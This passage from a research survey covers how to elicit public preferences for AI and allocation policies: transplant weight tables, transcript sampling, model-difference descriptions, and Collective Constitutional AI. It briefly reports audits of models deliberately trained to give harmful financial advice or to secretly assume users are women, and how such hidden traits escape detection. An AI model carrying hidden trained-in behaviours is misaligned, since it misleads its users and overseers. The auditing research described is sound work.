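| Short distance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the mean weights, P's lead on the first two results contributes 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.102. Q's lead on the two disadvantaged groups contributes 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.067, so P scores higher, by 0.564 to 0.529. With the second person's weights, P's lead contributes 0.061 and Q's contributes 0.155, so Q scores higher, by 0.587 to 0.493. Each of the second person's weights is within one standard deviation of the mean. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged everyone's weights, which maximizes the participants' average utility but would give this person the policy they like less.

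### The policy computed from the weights

To turn the average weights into a policy, Zilberstein and colleagues first calculated how a program with data on every future donor and patient would have allocated hearts from January to March 2019. They trained a neural network to reproduce those allocations without the future data, and tested it on a simulation of the rest of the year. They compared the network with the current American policy and with a "greedy" policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years.

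| Result | Current policy | Greedy | Optimized | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waitlist survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
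| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility relative to perfect foresight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimized policy is much better than the current one by the participants' standards, but most of the improvement did not require asking them about tradeoffs. Given the weights and ranges above, life years account for about nine tenths of the gain in utility. The greedy policy, which considers only life years, already reaches 0.92. Using the elicited weights helped mainly by raising the transplant rate for distressed areas from 60.8 to 66.2 percent.

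Waitlist survival had the second-largest weight, but it barely differs between these policies. Participants compared survival rates such as 53.5 and 67.4 percent, whereas survival was 87 percent under every simulated policy. This wouldn't matter if their preferences were linear, but if they care less about further gains once survival is high, the survival weight is too large for comparing these policies.

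The figure of 0.66 also depends on where each result's scale starts. If the scales started lower, the current policy's ratio would be higher, but the policies would rank the same. The simulation relies on predicted life years, which the greedy policy also uses to choose patients, so mistakes in the predictions could exaggerate the improvement.

### Choosing from a fixed set of policies

Because the tables in the heart study were hypothetical, researchers can reuse the weights when the patients or the available policies change, but some tables may describe results that no policy could achieve. Researchers could instead simulate real candidate policies first and ask people to choose among them.

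*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) took this approach with 25 policies for allocating scarce critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each policy ranked patients by age and days waited. The researchers used British data to simulate the life years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of getting a bed and of surviving in each of six age groups. They analyzed the answers of 193 online workers, who each compared ten pairs of policies picked by an algorithm and ten picked at random. The algorithm, from *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), chooses the questions that most improve the worst-case value of its eventual recommendation. At the end, each person compared the policy recommended from the algorithm's questions with the one recommended from the random questions.

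Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the first and 61 the second. This is good evidence that the answers contained real information, because people clicking at random would have split evenly. But participants took 6.5 minutes on average for the whole questionnaire, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each comparison of two policies with 14 figures each. Many probably looked at only a few rows. Johnston and colleagues also emphasize that 128 people gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave. This is weaker evidence of diverse values than it seems, because random clicking would also produce mostly different sequences.

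Vayanos and colleagues calculated how many questions such a choice might need. They simulated 20 kidney policies and measured worst-case regret, which is how much worse the recommended policy could be than the person's favorite. With eight well-chosen questions and perfectly accurate answers, regret fell to 40 percent of its level with no questions. With the largest answer errors they considered, it fell only from 132 to 90 percent of that same level. No committee member answered the questions in these calculations.

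In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) tested whether people understand the tables. Their example was software that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. They built a range of models, from the most accurate overall to the one with the most similar numbers of errors for black and white defendants. Reducing the gap between the groups from 158 errors to 21 increased the total from 1,253 to 1,651. Some participants explored the models with a graphical display, some used a text display, and a third group had neither.

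People answered 36.7 percent of the questions about tradeoffs correctly without a display, 55.8 percent with the graphics and 65.6 percent with the text. A good display helps a lot, but even with the better one, people got about a third of the answers wrong. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups, so researchers can't find out who has understood a table by asking them. *Orbit* (2024), a study of a tool for designing search rankings, found that 91 percent of designers who saw the metrics side by side said tradeoffs were easier to understand, compared with 50 percent of those without the tool. That finding deserves less weight because it relies on the designers' own ratings.

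The participants in Yu and colleagues' study also wanted different things. When choosing between equal treatment and accuracy, 21.8 percent picked the model with the smallest gap between the groups and 16.8 percent picked the one with the fewest errors. Seeing the tradeoffs made 22.3 percent trust the predictions more and 25.1 percent trust them less.

### What the table leaves out

Whoever chooses the rows of the table decides which outcomes people can weigh. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to the features on the screen, and suggest asking people beforehand which features to include. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports interviews with Los Angeles policymakers about software that matches homeless people with housing. The example they discussed treated all housing of one type as equivalent. One policymaker pointed out that older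 units may be in worse neighborhoods, and another that a shared shelter can re-traumatize someone who has spent a long time in jail. A table that counts placements would record these as successes. Such omissions are more serious when a policy is optimized for the listed outcomes, because an optimizer will give up any amount of an unlisted good for a small gain on a listed one.

People may also care how a system reaches its decisions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems. The systems differed in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly reject, who makes the decision, and whether applicants can appeal. Having a human make the final decision raised the chance that people chose a system by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections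 from 30 to 10 percent. The option to appeal added 16 points. This effect was nearly the same whether a system made few or many mistakes, which suggests that people don't value appeals only for correcting mistakes.

The descriptions did not say how often appeals succeed, so some people may have imagined better results than the error rate implied. Still, the study gives strong reason to doubt that people care only about a policy's results. A simple remedy is to add rows about procedure to the table. For example, the heart study could have told participants whether a formula or a doctor has the final say.

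Rates are the easiest chatbot outcomes to tabulate. Suppose one version declines 2 percent of questions about medicine doses and gets 3 percent of its answers wrong, while a more careful version declines 15 percent and gets 1 percent wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the careful version gives about 21 fewer wrong answers but declines 130 more questions. A table shows this tradeoff clearly, which no single transcript could do. It can also include a measure of political balance, such as the gap between how often the chatbot agrees to joke about each party's leader.

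These rates need more interpretation than a count of deaths. A refusal rate depends on which prompts the developer tests, and a high one is good if most of the prompts are dangerous. The rate also leaves out differences between refusals, such as whether the chatbot explains why it refused. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) varied this separately from how often the chatbot refused. Equal numbers of jokes about two leaders don't show balance if one set is affectionate and the other vicious.

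A deeper difference from the transplant case is also that people want life years for their own sake, whereas a refusal rate only measures how often the chatbot refused. Developers seldom learn whether an answer about a dose kept someone safe or a refusal sent them to a worse source. People who compare chatbots by their rates therefore still have to guess at the consequences, which is the problem Zilberstein and colleagues wanted to avoid by asking about ends.

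## Comparing policies by samples and summaries of behavior

People can't judge from a refusal rate whether they would approve of the refusals. They have to read some of them, and someone has to choose which ones. Nobody can read everything a chatbot writes, so people who judge a policy by its behavior see either a sample of transcripts or a summary of a larger sample, often written by another language model. The choice of sample can affect their judgment as much as the policy does.

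### Showing the moments that matter

Researchers first studied this problem with programs that play games. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, summarized a program's policy with short clips of the situations where its choice mattered most. Their method uses the program's own estimates Q(s, a) of the future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

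I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The gap is large when a self-driving car approaches its exit, because missing the exit means a long detour. It is close to zero when two streets lead home equally fast. The algorithm runs 50 games and keeps clips of the five most important situations.

Amir and Amir tested the method on three versions of a Pac-Man program, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched clips of two versions at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with the important clips as with random ones. If people were right half the time with random clips, for example, they would be right about 70 percent of the time with the important ones.

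A third set of clips showed the first situations the program met. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with the important clips as with these opening clips. The opening clips misled people most when they compared the best version with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suspect that the best version looked reckless because it took more risks early on. People's confidence also didn't reliably match their accuracy. With one pair of programs, they chose better after seeing the important clips but felt no surer, perhaps because viewers of a short summary don't know what it omits.

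In a second experiment with 48 people, a variant of the algorithm avoided near-duplicate clips. This made the odds of a correct choice 4.2 times as high for the two most similar programs.

Amir and Amir acknowledge two weaknesses in the formula. The importance scores come from the player's own estimates, so a bad player may not recognize a critical moment. The formula also fails when there are many possible actions, since one of them is always terrible. This rules it out for chatbots, because they could answer any prompt with an insult or a dangerous lie, and nearly every prompt would count as important.

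A better approach for chatbots is to compare two candidate policies' responses. *I Don't Think So* (2021) proposes this for game-playing programs. Two programs of very different skill can look alike in separate highlights if both handle the critical moments well, so the method shows situations where they would act differently. For chatbots, these would be prompts that one answers and the other declines. Showing only these prompts makes the choice clear, but it also makes the chatbots look more different than they are.

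### Summaries in words

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write the summary. They turned 50 runs of a program in a simple grid world into text and asked GPT-4 Turbo to describe the program's policy. One summary described a program that moves along the right-hand wall until it meets an obstacle. Six experts watched videos of the programs and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the model's summaries covered 81 percent of the experts' points, and the experts agreed with 82 percent of the model's points.

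In a study with 192 people, 75.5 percent said the text was better than highlight clips for understanding the program. But when they had to match a summary to one of three programs, readers of the text were not significantly more accurate than viewers of the clips on any of the three questions, though they were significantly more confident on one. Some participants praised the text for explaining why the program acted as it did, but the language model's input was only a log of observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses.

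People can also understand more without noticing. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about a team of programs more accurately with a new kind of summary than with the old kind, but they rated the new kind only slightly more complete and no better in other respects. As with outcome tables, ratings are a poor substitute for testing what people have learned.

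Examples can also summarize models that make predictions instead of taking actions. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) chose examples for both importance and variety. In a user study on stock prices, participants who saw these examples understood the model's overall behavior better. Intensive care clinicians also preferred them for a model that predicts heart rates, but only three took part.

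### Judging groups of responses

Some properties belong to a set of responses and not to any one of them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give the example of asking an image generator for a software engineer. A rater has no reason to prefer a picture of a man to one of a woman, but could reasonably object if nearly all the pictures showed men. They therefore apply the Bradley-Terry model to groups of responses to the same prompt, giving each group its own score.

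They trained an image generator to prefer groups of images that showed an occupation with every combination of two genders and three races over groups from the original model. They measured gender balance as the chance that two randomly picked images show different genders, which is at most 0.5. The chance was 0.11 for the original model, equivalent to a 94 to 6 split. It rose to 0.28 (83 to 17) with training on single comparisons and to 0.35 (77 to 23) with groups of six. Training the model to imitate the balanced images gave 0.32 (80 to 20), so most of the improvement didn't require comparing groups.

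The training method scores a group by averaging its members' scores. If replacing one man with a woman raises an all-male group's score, replacing all the men with women raises it more. The formula therefore can't represent a preference for balance. Only the training data and the limits on how far the model can move keep the model from overshooting.

In these experiments, Wang and colleagues either decided which group was better based on how they had built the groups or had GPT-4o decide, so no person compared groups. When GPT-4o labeled the groups in a test on general instructions, comparing groups worked no better than comparing single responses. A later method, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), automatically measures how much responses differ in meaning and rewards variety. This can prevent repetition, but the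 reward for variety is based on an assumption that people want it, not on their judgments.

Ordinary training can remove variety that people would want to keep. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, a model can produce the majority's favorite far more often than the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. Under standard training with a penalty weight of 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, the ratio of A to B becomes (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98 percent of the time. A reader who sees a hundred transcripts can notice that the minority's answer has almost disappeared, which isn't visible from a single transcript showing an answer that most people like.

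People can judge sets of responses, but their accuracy depends on how the responses are displayed. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed people sets of short, model-written texts for a fantasy game, either as a plain list or as a graph that merged the shared wording. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more varied. For specific questions, such as which name appeared most often, they were more accurate with the list, by 6 points for one set of 20 texts and by 10 points for two sets. A developer who wants people to judge both variety and content should probably show both the graph and the list.

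### Automatic descriptions of how models differ

A language model can read far more transcripts than a person can and describe the patterns in them. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o read pairs of responses from two models and propose ways they differ, such as formality or friendliness. Other language models then scored new pairs on each difference. From these scores, a simple statistical model could tell which model wrote which response 80 percent of the time, but it predicted which response people preferred only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing in both cases. The differences that distinguish two models evidently predict people's preferences only weakly.

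Dunlap and colleagues also compared their method with the findings of 200 people who had read answers by ChatGPT and by humans. The method found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts, which is probably the difference users would most want to know about.

*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether descriptions of two models help a reader work out which model gave which answers. The reader, a language model, saw both models' answers to three new questions, along with either the two descriptions or a few sample answers from each model. The last column shows the results of a simple rule that assigns the better-scoring answers to the stronger model.

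| Topic | With descriptions | With sample answers | Knowing only which model is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| Willingness to accept changes to its goals | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preference for short-term reward | 80% | 95% | 60% |

In physics and mathematics, the descriptions improved on knowing which model was better overall by only three points. They helped much more on the two safety topics, where sample answers did better still. But much of the samples' advantage came from style, because some models repeat telltale phrases. When Yang and colleagues removed the stylistic clues, the descriptions did best. A reader can therefore recognize a model without understanding how it behaves. The human part of the study didn't test understanding either, because the eighteen volunteers rated the descriptions (above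 4 out of 5 for clarity, relevance and informativeness) but did not use them to predict anything.

Newer methods test each statement in a description separately. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model before and after a change. One language model proposes a difference, and another uses it to score new responses without labels showing which version wrote them. Pope and colleagues measure how often a response from the version predicted to score higher outscores one from the other version, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. When the change was an instruction to adopt a persona, the rate was 94 percent on the topic where they had found the difference and 88 percent on other topics.

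Real changes were harder to describe. After researchers edited some of a model's stored facts, 41 of 135 proposed differences passed the statistical test on one set of prompts, but the figures were only 63 and 57 percent. A proposed difference can be true of the model on average and still barely help predict its next response.

A statement can also be reliable but rarely apply. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, studied a model trained on risky financial advice. The statement that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice applied to only 3.4 percent of 500 new prompts, or about 17, but identified the right model every time it applied. If we count correct minus incorrect identifications, this statement scores the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 51.7 percent of the time. Someone choosing a chatbot would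 care far more about the harmful advice, so a description should report both how often a statement applies and how often it is right.

Neither method that Kempf and colleagues tested detected that another model had been trained to assume its users were women. The tests used ordinary chatbot prompts, few of which gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption. Asking the model to describe itself is unlikely to reveal what such prompts miss, since *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models describe themselves in generic terms.

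### How many transcripts a reader needs

If a chatbot fails in a share p of its conversations, the chance that n random transcripts include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If it fails in one of every 1,000 conversations, someone who reads 50 transcripts has about a 5 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of seeing a failure. For a 95 percent chance, they would need to read about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, the number needed for a 95 percent chance is 3 divided by the failure rate.

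By the same formula, a chatbot that fails in 5.8 percent of conversations still has a 5 percent chance of producing 50 transcripts without a failure. A reader who finds no failures in 50 transcripts can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 6 percent.

Comparing two rates is harder than spotting a failure. Suppose one policy refuses 2 percent of requests and another 4 percent. The usual formula for the number of transcripts needed from each policy is

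n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between two equal policies to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates, n is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140. At a minute per transcript, reading both sets would take 38 hours.

Suppose one policy refuses in 2 percent of transcripts and another in 4 percent. A reader who sees 50 transcripts from each will see, on average, one refusal from the first and two from the second. The second policy will show more refusals only about 61 percent of the time. The two will tie 21 percent of the time, and the first will show more in the remaining 18 percent. People should therefore get rates from an outcome table and use transcripts to judge what the responses are like.

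### Who picks the transcripts

Besides selecting conversations at random, a developer can take equal numbers from each kind of request, which is called stratified selection, or look for the worst responses. Suppose the chatbot that answers questions about doses, elections and jokes fails only on jokes, which make up 10 percent of its traffic. If the developer shows the reader 20 of 10,000 conversations, the stratified set includes seven about jokes.

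| Selection | Fails in 1 of 1,000 conversations | Fails in 1 of 100 | Fails in 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2% chance of seeing a failure | 18% chance | 88% chance |
| Stratified | 7% chance | 52% chance | All seven jokes fail |
| Worst 20 | About 10 failures | 20 failures | 20 failures |

Random selection can miss rare failures and rare kinds of request. If a tenth of requests are for jokes, a random sample of 20 has a 12 percent chance of including none. Stratified selection guarantees that jokes appear but doesn't show how common they are. If every joke fails, about a third of the reader's sample is bad, compared with a tenth of the traffic. The developer also has to choose the categories, and readers can miss a problem that affects only one party's candidate if the category is as broad as "elections".

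Selecting the worst responses is the best way to learn what a failure looks like, but it doesn't show how often failures happen. The reader sees the same 20 failures whether the chatbot fails once in 100 conversations or once in ten. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that importance scores like Amir and Amir's tend to pick out extreme behavior and are most useful when the stakes are high. Worst-case selection also depends on the person or program scoring the conversations, and a scorer that looks for rudeness won't find confident errors about doses.

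This gives the person who selects the transcripts a lot of power. A policy that fails once in 1,000 conversations produces about 50 failures in 50,000. From these conversations, its supporters could show 50 flawless transcripts and its opponents could show 50 failures, all of them genuine. Selection can also be unfair by accident. If a developer shows the worst 20 of 100,000 conversations for one policy and the worst 20 of 1,000 for another, the first will look worse even if the policies are identical.

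To compare two policies fairly, the developer should use the same prompts and the same number of conversations for both, and fix the selection rule before anyone reads the results. The developer could show a random set to convey typical behavior and a worst-case set to convey failures, and state how common each kind of failure is. Amir and Amir likewise recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so they don't give a striking event too much weight. To show whether the chatbot treats two parties equally, the developer should present matching requests about them side by side, because a random sample will rarely contain such a pair.

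The comparison also depends on where the conversations come from. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) takes people's recorded coding sessions and replays them with different AI agents, using a simulated version of each person to write the messages. Some participants said that their simulated self wrote more formally than they do, or kept insisting on something they would have dropped. An agent might respond differently to the real person.

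### Testing whether readers can predict behavior

The most direct test of a summary or a sample is whether it helps people predict what the policy will do next. A developer could set aside prompts that neither the readers nor the summary's writer have seen, and run each through the chatbot several times. The developer would then randomly assign people to read the summary, sample transcripts, or nothing, and ask them all to estimate how likely the chatbot is to answer each new prompt.

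The third group is necessary because people can guess a lot from common sense, just as knowing which model was stronger explained most of the accuracy in physics. If a chatbot refuses 2 percent of requests, someone who predicts that it will answer everything is right 98 percent of the time. The test should therefore include many prompts that the chatbot might refuse, or on which the two policies differ. Asking people to predict whether the chatbot will answer also avoids the problem with recognition tests, which people can pass by noticing a model's style.

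Summaries are easier to test if they are written as predictions. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) instructs a language model to state each finding as a precise prediction that specifies the kind of request and the expected response. Testing a new prompt can disprove "declines to joke about named colleagues" far more easily than a vague summary such as "balances humor with respect."

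Developers need to test real readers because people generalize from examples in different ways. Some may expect the policy to do what it did in similar cases, while others may infer a goal and predict actions that serve it. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* simulated both kinds of reader and found that each reconstructed a policy best from examples chosen for its own way of generalizing. In some settings, reconstructions were much worse when the examples had been chosen for the other kind of reader.

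Predicting behavior may become easier as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that more capable models behave more consistently across settings, so predicting their choices takes less information about each setting. However, the predictions came from a statistical method, and members of the public may not find the same patterns.

A developer can also check whether reading the samples changes anyone's mind. In *SWE-WhatIf*, participants predict which agent will do best, read the replays side by side, rank the agents, and only then learn which was which. A ranking that matches the prediction may mean the replays confirmed it or the participant ignored them. Asking participants to predict new behavior can help tell these apart, because those who ignored the replays should do no better than people who never saw them.

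## Asking people to write, vote on and compare rules

Members of the public can write and judge rules for what a chatbot should do before anyone trains it, whereas transcripts and summaries let them react to what it already does. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that runs public consultations on AI, tried this with about a thousand Americans. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public.

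Constitutional AI is a training method that uses a list of short instructions. For each prompt, a grading model receives two responses and one instruction, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", and picks the response that fits the instruction better. These picks replace some of the human choices in RLHF. A developer who edits the list can change the trained model's behavior on many prompts without asking anyone to compare new responses.

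### From public statements to principles

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter produced a lot of spam and nonsense. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The organizers started the list with 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could add one.

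By the end there were 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or incomprehensible statements and reworded some others. It also removed requests that this kind of training can't satisfy, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity. This left 275 statements, and the average participant had voted on at most one in seven of them.

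Polis placed the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted similarly close together, and a clustering algorithm divided them into two groups. In the raw data, which included some people the organizers later excluded, one group had 708 members and the other 386.

The organizers wanted statements that both groups supported, so they ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*:

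GAC(s) = product over all groups g of P(agree | g, s)

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s. Suppose two equal-sized groups agree with a statement at rates of 95 and 50 percent. Pooled support is 72.5 percent, but the score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The table compares this statement with three others.

| First group agrees | Second group agrees | Pooled support | Score |
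|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 0.475 |
| 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0.526 |
| 100% | 72% | 86% | 0.720 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 |

Only the last of these would have made it into the constitution, because the effective threshold was a score of 0.723. The researchers arrived at this threshold by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then taking the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas as well. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half fell below the threshold.

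The formula does not weight groups by size. If 95 percent of a group of 708 people and 50 percent of a group of 386 agreed, pooled support would be 79 percent, but the score would still be 0.475. This protects the smaller group, but it also makes the result depend on how the algorithm divides people into groups. To reach the threshold, two groups with equal support needed about 85 percent agreement each, while three would have needed about 90 percent.

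Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting public constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appear in Anthropic's constitution. The public asked for objectivity and for accessibility to people with disabilities more often than Anthropic did.

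The organizers could have done almost every step differently, and Anthropic's blog post on the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, discusses many of the alternatives.

| Decision | What the organizers did | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Asked US adults familiar with generative AI | Ask people in other countries, or members of AI affinity groups |
| Platform | Used Polis | Use All Our Ideas, for which they had built a prototype |
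| Seed statements | Based 7 of the 21 on Anthropic's constitution | Pick a different set of examples |
| Selection | Matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution | Keep every statement and weight it by its score |
| Repeated ideas | Merged them | Keep them, so that popular ideas count for more |
| Wording | Rewrote each statement as an instruction | Put the original statement into a fixed template |
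| Training prompts | Used the same prompts as for Anthropic's constitution | Write prompts to which the public's principles apply |

Anthropic calls the choice of prompts "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any prompt in the set. It is also unsure whether merging was right. Together, these decisions gave the organizers a lot of influence over the result, though none of them looks like an attempt to steer it.

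### How the trained models differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they call the standard constitution, and kept everything else the same. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes, including disability and physical appearance. The two models scored almost the same on a broad test of language understanding (72.3 percent for the public model and 72.4 for the standard one) and on grade-school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful but slightly favored the standard model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning 53 percent of comparisons.

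Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model declined to take a view. Asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the public model said yes and the standard model changed the subject. Because these prompts were written to provoke differences, they can't show how often ordinary users would notice one. On survey questions about politics, however, the public model seems to have declined more often than the standard model, which fits the public's preference for objectivity.

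The experiment is good evidence that a developer can replace a constitution without making the model less capable. It is weaker evidence about the value of public input, because it didn't include a third model trained on, say, a new list by a different team at Anthropic. Such a list might have reduced bias too. With only one model per constitution, we also can't tell how much the results would have changed if the organizers had merged the statements differently.

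### What the participants did not vote on

Participants approved or rejected statements one at a time. Nobody asked them whether they accepted the 75 principles as a set, and they never judged the model trained on those principles.

Broad support for each principle doesn't guarantee support for the whole list. If 90 percent of people approve of each of 75 principles, the average person rejects seven or eight of them. If the approvals are independent, only about one person in 2,700 approves of every principle. Most people would probably accept a list with a few principles they dislike, but that depends on which ones they dislike and what the list leaves out.

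The principles can also conflict. One favors the response most likely to go along with a user's questions "without filter", while another favors the response that least encourages unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such tradeoffs to the model. They also gave every principle the same weight, although some probably matter more to people than others.

The principle "Choose the response that is least scary" therefore has the same status as the one against harming anyone. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model refused. Someone who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threats, and could be annoyed that it won't write scary stories.

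Selecting for consensus also removed the most divisive questions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the two groups disagreed about whether the AI should put the common good above individual rights and whether it should prioritize marginalized communities. The organizers left out both the statement favoring the common good and one favoring individual liberty. The public constitution therefore leaves the model's behavior open where people disagree most, though the model still has to respond when the two conflict in a user's request.

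Other researchers have since used the list as a measure of what Americans want. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) turns each of the list's 75 principles into 40 questions and compares models by their answers to all 3,000. A high score means that a model's answers agree with statements that were each popular on their own, which is useful to know but isn't the same as public approval of the model.

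### Comparing complete constitutions

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge whole constitutions. It distinguishes *contextual principles*, which come from people's reactions to actual responses, from *general principles*, which express concerns people have before seeing any response. For example, a rule against sounding dismissive when asking for clarification is contextual, and a rule that an AI should protect privacy is general.

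Contextual principles capture details of tone and style that people might not think of in advance. But annotators have no reason to mention things the model already does well or that rarely come up. In Bell and colleagues' keyword count, fairness appeared in 0.7 percent of annotators' written reasons for preferring a response, compared with 11.5 percent of PRISM participants' general descriptions of how AI should behave. The figures for safety were 2.5 and 10.7 percent.

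Bell and colleagues therefore built a constitution with five principles of each type. A language model turned people's written reasons and general statements into candidate principles, and an algorithm grouped similar ones and selected the final ten. For comparison, they used an earlier method to infer ten principles from annotators' choices alone, and nearly all of these concerned clarity, detail and style.

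They showed both constitutions, in random order, to 51 people recruited online.

| Question | Mixed constitution | Constitution from choices alone | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which do you prefer for governing AI in the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which did you rate as more morally grounded? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which did you rate as more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
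| Which did you rate as more acceptable to a diverse community? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Another 50 people rated principles individually, three from each constitution. Average personal agreement was high for both, at 4.44 out of 5 for the mixed constitution and 4.57 for the other, and the difference was not significant. On all nine measures, the average was slightly higher for the constitution that lost the direct comparison.

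Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, and people's explanations largely support this. Accuracy was the reason people gave most often for their choice of constitution, but the principle about accuracy ranked tenth of 20 when people rated principles one at a time. One participant pointed out that only the mixed constitution addressed false or harmful information. People can notice what a constitution lacks when they compare two complete lists, but they have no reason to object to a principle like "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" when they rate it alone.

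Part of the contrast may come from the format. Ratings averaging about 4.4 out of 5 leave little room for differences, and a direct choice reveals preferences that separate ratings don't capture. The comparison was also uneven, since one list barely mentioned ethics. The study shows that people can tell a broad constitution from a narrow one, but not that they could choose sensibly between two broad ones that resolve conflicts differently.

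These participants didn't judge a trained model either. Bell and colleagues trained a model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, but withheld the responses from participants because many of the prompts were toxic. The model trained on the mixed constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of its responses, compared with 37 percent for the other model, which supports the participants' choice. The researchers regard their constitutions as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

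### Single rules, packages and tradeoffs

Voting on single statements takes little effort, and a thousand people can cover hundreds of them. It works best for finding rules that hardly anybody opposes. Comparing whole sets of rules can also reveal omissions and conflicts, but when people choose between two constitutions, the developer can't tell which rules decided the choice.

Researchers can find out by varying the rules within each package, as in the survey on hiring systems described earlier. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this design, called a conjoint experiment, for proposals to regulate AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Respondents compared three pairs of proposals on each topic. The proposals differed in features such as whether they aimed at safety or innovation and whether government or technology firms were in charge.

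A developer could do the same with model rules. Each person would need to compare only a few pairs of constitutions. The usual analysis estimates the average effect of adding each rule. The developer would need many more answers to learn whether people want one rule only when another is present.

Approval votes also don't force people to choose between two things they want. For *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) made 1,649 US adults choose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Each of ten scenarios set two of these values against each other. In one, a user with little savings asks for a resignation letter, effective immediately, after a bad day at work. The AI can write it at once, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the user's finances and options, which the researchers count as helpfulness.

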